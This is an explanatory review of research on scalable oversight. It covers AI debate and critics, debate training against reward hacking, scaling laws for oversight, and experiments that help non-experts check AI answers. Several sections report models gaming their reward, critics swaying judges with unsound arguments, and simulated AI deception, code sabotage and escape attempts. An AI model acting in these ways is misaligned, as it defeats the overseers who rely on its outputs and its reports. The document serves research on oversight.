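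| Task, stronger model and judge | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Debate's gain in accuracy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 1.3 | 82% → 31% |
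| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the top three rows and made no significant difference in the bottom two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain in the top row fell from 14.0 to 7.3 because the judge did better in consultancy.

One difference between the pairings where debate helped and the others is that the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. In the bottom two rows, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

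The other difference is how the judge used the criticism. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the correct verdict. Judges nearly always did so in the top three rows, but in the bottom two they checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the criticism instead. Neither condition was met in those two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

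Elasky and colleagues tested the first condition more directly by replacing the judge in the top row with the same model that played the critic. The new judge did much better than the original in consultancy and about the same in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy. The judge rejected right answers about as often under both methods. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives the worse error in training because they reward a model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

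In the earlier example, users approved 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so halving the assistant's errors raised overall approval exactly as much as raising the approval rate for wrong answers by 10 percentage points. If a critic cut the 70% to 62%, halving the errors would raise overall approval 1.4 times as much as that 10-point increase.

Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right answers when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's first statement raised its acceptance rate by 33 percentage points for right answers, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

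That first statement provided most of the benefit. When the researchers removed all the later speeches, the judge in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rest. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critique made no significant difference with the larger Qwen models and made the judge worse with the smaller ones.

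In June 2026, the researchers updated their post with mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. One of those gains, with the gpt-oss models, is doubtful. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it was also 0.75 when the judge saw only the answer. Consultancy had lowered the judge's score, and debate had not raised it.

Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may often be "rubber stamping" the critic's view. In one Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop probably reflects harder questions, since good critics make mistakes mostly on hard ones. But in all three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's, which suggests that a judge can work through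 a problem step by step and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

If judges mostly follow the critic, they gain by trusting a better checker, as a patient might by asking a pharmacist. This differs greatly from the original case for debate, in which the judge needs to trust neither side. The researchers did not train the critic to win, so it had no incentive to mislead anyone. One commenter called the method a grader with extra scaffolding rather than adversarial debate.

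### What happens when the models train to win

Training rewards the advisers for finding the judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success with such training, in debates where the judge could not see the story being discussed and each debater was assigned a side. The 2026 studies let a model write its own answer and test whether that answer improves.

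In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a stand-in for training. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer kept whichever of several solutions the judge rated highest, much as training favours answers that earn high scores. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the judge's ratings but made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. The main experiment had only 28 questions, partly because the versions with rebuttals cost about $500 per question.

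Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did the full training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in whatever scores it, so its reward rises while its real performance gets worse. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on a stand-in for human approval had a similar problem.

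Kenton and colleagues gave a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

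| What the reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The known right answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, though that is only two percentage points. More importantly, accuracy levelled off near its peak with debate, and the judge's performance held steady for much longer. In the baseline, accuracy fell after the peak and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even as the reward kept rising. A plateau is much safer than a decline on a task without known answers, because a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop.

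The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as raters do in RLHF. This led to faster reward hacking than the baseline did.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the loss. Replies had not helped with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from replies, but they measured only single verdicts and left open whether replies might help in training.

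Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a less reassuring study from the same year by Wells and colleagues, in which training on debates made the solver more accurate but worsened reward hacking. They point out that Wells and colleagues started with a model that had already largely mastered that study's easier mathematics problems, then restricted how much it could reason. Their own newer study used harder problems and more capable models, but nobody has tested which difference explains the opposite results.

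In both studies, the critic learned to influence the judge with unsound criticism as well as sound objections. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate leads to this unless the developer restrains the players. In their early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

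With debate, the model also needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch taught it to solve problems. Playing both roles may interfere with learning either one, and using a separate model for each would double the memory required. The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run rewarded using the right answers.

Results differ on whether a developer needs to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment got nearly all the benefit from an untrained critic, but in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its method may not have pushed the proposer hard enough for a trained critic to matter.

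Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to help a judge that was worse at mathematics. They took solutions from a fixed model and used the right answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the critic's arguments too rarely changed them.

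Debate training would not make users better at checking answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard the critic after training, so users would see only the solver's first answer. A patient would benefit if the assistant made fewer mistakes, but would be no better at spotting the remaining ones. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on subjects that, unlike mathematics problems, don't have definite answers.

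### As the gap grows

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the judge is much weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as this gap widens. They had models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it, then rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 above an opponent should score about 10 points in every 11 games.

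Engels and colleagues measured general ability using the ratings that models earn from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, though they acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model is. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill on each side of each game.

From these lines, they calculated how well oversight would work if developers built it up in stages. A trusted model would oversee a somewhat stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 70% of the time succeed together only 49% of the time. Using the best number of stages for each game, they estimated these success rates for a total gap of 400 points:

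| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It looks much better than the estimates for the other games because random play almost never wins those.

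The underlying debate results are more encouraging than that figure. On three of the four question sets, more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at winning, so having stronger models on both sides did not overwhelm the judge. But each set had only 20 questions, and the 400-point success rates are projections from the fitted lines, not observed results. The models were also only following instructions to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

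## Experiments in helping a non-expert check an answer

Debate gives a judge more arguments to weigh. Other researchers have tried to make checking easier by showing people sources, splitting a large decision into small ones, or having a machine do part of the work. To find out whether these methods help, the researchers need someone else to grade people's verdicts, because the people giving them can't tell whether they are right.

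*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed an experimental design that researchers now call sandwiching, because the model sits between two groups of people. It knows more than the non-experts who supervise it, but experts can still judge its work. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score only the result. If the score is close to what expert supervision would achieve, the non-experts' method might also work on tasks that no expert can judge.

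In one possible experiment, a model reads a whole research paper and its supervisors read only the abstract. The supervisors question the model and settle on answers about the paper. The experimenters then compare those answers with the answers of people who read the whole paper. The supervisors' satisfaction would be a poor measure because they might be pleased with work that only looks good, as one reply to Cotra's post warned.

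Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People chatted with a language model to draw out what it knew, then answered hard questions from two existing test sets, whose answer keys took the place of the experts. They report that this worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" and call it a proof of concept. The result was encouraging because the patient with the Paxlovid prescription has much the same kind of chat.

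Later researchers have struggled to get the same benefit, partly because models now make fewer mistakes. Someone who overrules a model improves accuracy only if they correct more answers than they spoil. Suppose they correct half of the model's errors. If the model is right 60% of the time, they gain 20 percentage points, and they would have to spoil a third of its right answers to cancel the gain. If it is right 95% of the time, they gain 2.5 points, and spoiling one right answer in 38 cancels it.

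In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants did no better than the model they were checking. Jain and colleagues note a similar result for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, and pairing it with a person didn't improve on its performance alone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used only question sets on which a test model scored below 70%, so that people would have something to correct. They considered more than forty sets and kept eight, often rejecting sets because models already did too well on them. Experiments like this can show whether people help on questions that are still hard for models, but those questions are a small and unusual part of what most users ask.

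### Sources, explanations and second opinions

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 members of the public to check 15 answers that an AI had drawn from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers matched these to the right ones in format and detail so that participants couldn't identify them by style. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a language model's explanation.

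| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted, *a* (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted, *b* (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy are too small to be reliable, even though there is a very large difference in *b*. People who read an explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, and scored well only because most answers were right. The paragraphs made people somewhat more suspicious of every answer, so they rejected a few more of both the wrong and the right ones.

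The instructions described the explanation as a check by "a different AI", but the researchers had told that model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. Participants who saw the explanation trusted it no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did, as if its answers had been checked.

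Explanations did less harm when people could also see the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was right about half of them. Participants could use its verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and adding an explanation made no detectable difference to either figure.

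For each claim, two documents were one click away, and 64% of participants opened both every time. In earlier experiments that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links. Every group had the documents, so Warren and colleagues can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without them. The researchers had also removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

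Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes what it finds, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They asked raters to judge 280 sentences for which its confidence was low, showing different groups different parts of its output and giving one group no help. Raters without help were right about 71.3% of the sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was correct and 61.5% of those where it was wrong. For raters who saw only the search results and quotations, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second difference could easily be chance.

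Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised raters' accuracy to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but made them significantly worse on the sentences it had misjudged. Showing two opposing arguments had no clear effect on either group of sentences. None of the nine kinds of help tested reliably made people better at catching the fact-checker's mistakes. The quotations worked best because they helped people accept its correct verdicts and did no harm otherwise.

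Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model rather than a single verdict, in random order and each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the majority answer of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without the list and 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, raters did 7.3 points better with the list. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time in two of the datasets. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the list caused these differences.

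An assistant could also decline to answer when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI adviser on personal finance that sometimes does this. People who considered themselves experts became more willing to take the advice they did get, while the others tended to become less willing. The advice was always appropriate, so the experiment can't show whether either group would have rejected bad advice. It does suggest that when an assistant admits its limits, some of the people who most need its good answers may become less willing to accept them.

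### Sending each question to the person or the model

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer can get better results than either alone by giving each question to whichever is more likely to answer it correctly. Jain and colleagues tried this with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as the fact-checker's confidence.

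The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the raters' majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of runs agreed, the raters were more accurate than the fact-checker, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters also had the search results and quotations.

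The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences that they then scored, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. In a later round, when raters had more practice, those without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing raters the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

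The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which has the same lead researcher, found no such gain. It used 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and a committee of three raters was right 62.5% of the time. At least one of the two was right on 78.0% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored almost 13 points higher than Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 points lower, on average, than always using the more accurate of the two.

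Choosing well requires knowing when the model is wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but that was apparently not enough. The fact-checker in the earlier study could search the web and had 50 attempts at each sentence, so its confidence may have been more reliable, but the tasks were also very different.

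Encouragingly, the newer study found that people without domain knowledge had more to add to a model's answers than a second model did. Someone who always picked the better of Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with about 78% or 79% for someone who always picked the better of the raters' answers and either model's. However, nobody found a reliable way to use what the raters could add.

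For the verapamil question, this kind of sorting works only if the assistant has some sign that it may be wrong. If the assistant answered "no reported interactions" in all 50 attempts, the question would never reach a pharmacist.

### Asking for small choices

A person who can't judge a long document may still be able to answer simple questions about what they want from it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to planning a website. The user starts with a vague request, such as a site for sharing recipes. The system divides the project into a tree of smaller topics and asks the user to pick or rank options for each. Users can reply that they don't care or don't know. Each reply changes the later questions, and at the end a model writes a detailed plan for the developers.

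The study follows the sandwiching design, but models played most of the human parts. One language model played the non-expert, and another played the expert, marking each plan against a list of the user's requirements. The table shows the share of requirements the plans met across 37 websites.

| Model writing the plan | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
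| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues advertise a 54% improvement, based on Gemini's rise from 36% with ordinary conversation to 55% with their method. But ordinary conversation had made Gemini's plans worse than asking no questions. The improvement over no questions is about 19% for Gemini and very small for Claude. Human judges who scored some of the finished websites preferred those built from the small choices. The only real user was one hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The plans met more requirements as the user made more choices, but this test didn't compare the method with another.

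The method suits questions on which the user is the authority, such as whether they want visitors to rate recipes. But the patient's preferences have no bearing on whether ritonavir slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the patient would have to answer "I don't know" to most of the relevant questions. Zhou and colleagues say the system isn't meant for safety-critical uses.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its answers broke a requirement that was still on the screen. For instance, it proposed delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one.

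Participants accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged when the assistant had asked them questions, and 39% when it had not. The questions also raised acceptance of good answers from 61% to 76%, so they made participants more accepting in general but no better at telling good answers from faulty ones. When the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, participants accepted 60% of faulty answers, compared with 43% for errors on other topics. Seeing these errors took no domain knowledge, so Zheng and colleagues probably measured a loss of attention. Participants spent 55 seconds reading the answer after being asked questions, compared with 81 seconds without them.

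### Checking one piece at a time

Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy adviser. The usual theory assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out what happens when the checker is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

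Their result depends on two probabilities. Let *f* be the chance that a check passes a false claim even though the person carries it out correctly, and let *w* be the chance that the person carries it out wrongly. At worst, a botched check always passes. A false claim then survives one round with a probability of at most

*f* + (1 − *f*)*w*,

and it survives *n* rounds with at most that figure to the power of *n*. A single failed check ends the review. A true claim is therefore sure to survive only if the person gets every check right, which has a probability of at least (1 − *w*)ⁿ, provided the AI always supplies what the check needs.

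Suppose *f* is one half. A real check like this can test the result of multiplying two large tables of numbers. It uses a quick calculation with randomly chosen numbers, which exposes a wrong result at least half the time.

| Rounds | False claim accepted at most, *w* = 1% | True claim accepted at least, *w* = 1% | False claim accepted at most, *w* = 10% | True claim accepted at least, *w* = 10% |
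|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 99.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 97.0% | 16.6% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 34.9% |

A careless checker can keep out false claims by doing more rounds, but may also reject most of the true ones. Splitting a task into small checks is therefore worthwhile only if each one is very easy. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five quick checks take the same total effort as one full calculation but let through at most 3.3% of false claims instead of 6.2%. If they assume the full calculation is half as demanding, it also meets their targets.

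Random checks are also weak when an error can be confined to one part of an answer. Suppose an AI claims that a conference timetable has no clashes, and the organiser tests one of 50 requirements at random, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. If there is a single clash, *f* is 98%. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes would need almost 150 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. It would be better to check all 50 requirements in order.

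No people took part in these examples, so the figures for human error are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that suggests *w* can be high. Each judge in that experiment saw one step of an argument, but judgements of the steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Their formula shows why asking the assistant "are you sure?" ten times doesn't help the patient. A false claim could pass that check every time, so *f* could be 1, and the limit stays at 100% however many rounds there are. Reading the leaflet is a real check, but reading it five times still counts as one check, because an interaction the leaflet omits will be missing every time. The theorem requires each new check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim that has passed all the earlier ones. For medical questions, it is hard to see who could supply that probability.

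### Proofs that a computer checks

A program can check some claims almost perfectly. A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and checks whether each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an excellent task for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The user doesn't need to be able to judge the proof, and its tone and length don't affect the result.

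Proving things about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. They started from existing tests that feed a library unusual input to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they automatically turned these tests into formal statements, for which Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

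Someone has to read the statement that Claude proved, but not the 180 million lines, which nobody could read. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement covers 239 test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of their own built-in checks.

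That is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it is a much weaker claim than "this software is safe". A program can run smoothly and still send a password to the wrong person. A library that reads the dates of photographs could get every date wrong and satisfy the statement, unless its tests checked the dates. A novice who hears that the library is "proved secure" needs to know enough about security to ask what the proof left out, which is the same difficulty as noticing a missing warning about a medicine.

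Non-experts can check an answer most easily when the claim is simple. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand that statement, and a reader who knows the formal language can confirm that the computer's version means the same thing.

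The claim "These two drugs are safe together" is also short, but nobody has a formal definition of "safe" that covers every dose and every patient. A proof checker could confirm that the claim follows from a table of drugs and the enzymes that break them down. But if the table left out ritonavir's effect on the enzyme that clears verapamil, the patient would get the wrong advice even though the proof was valid.
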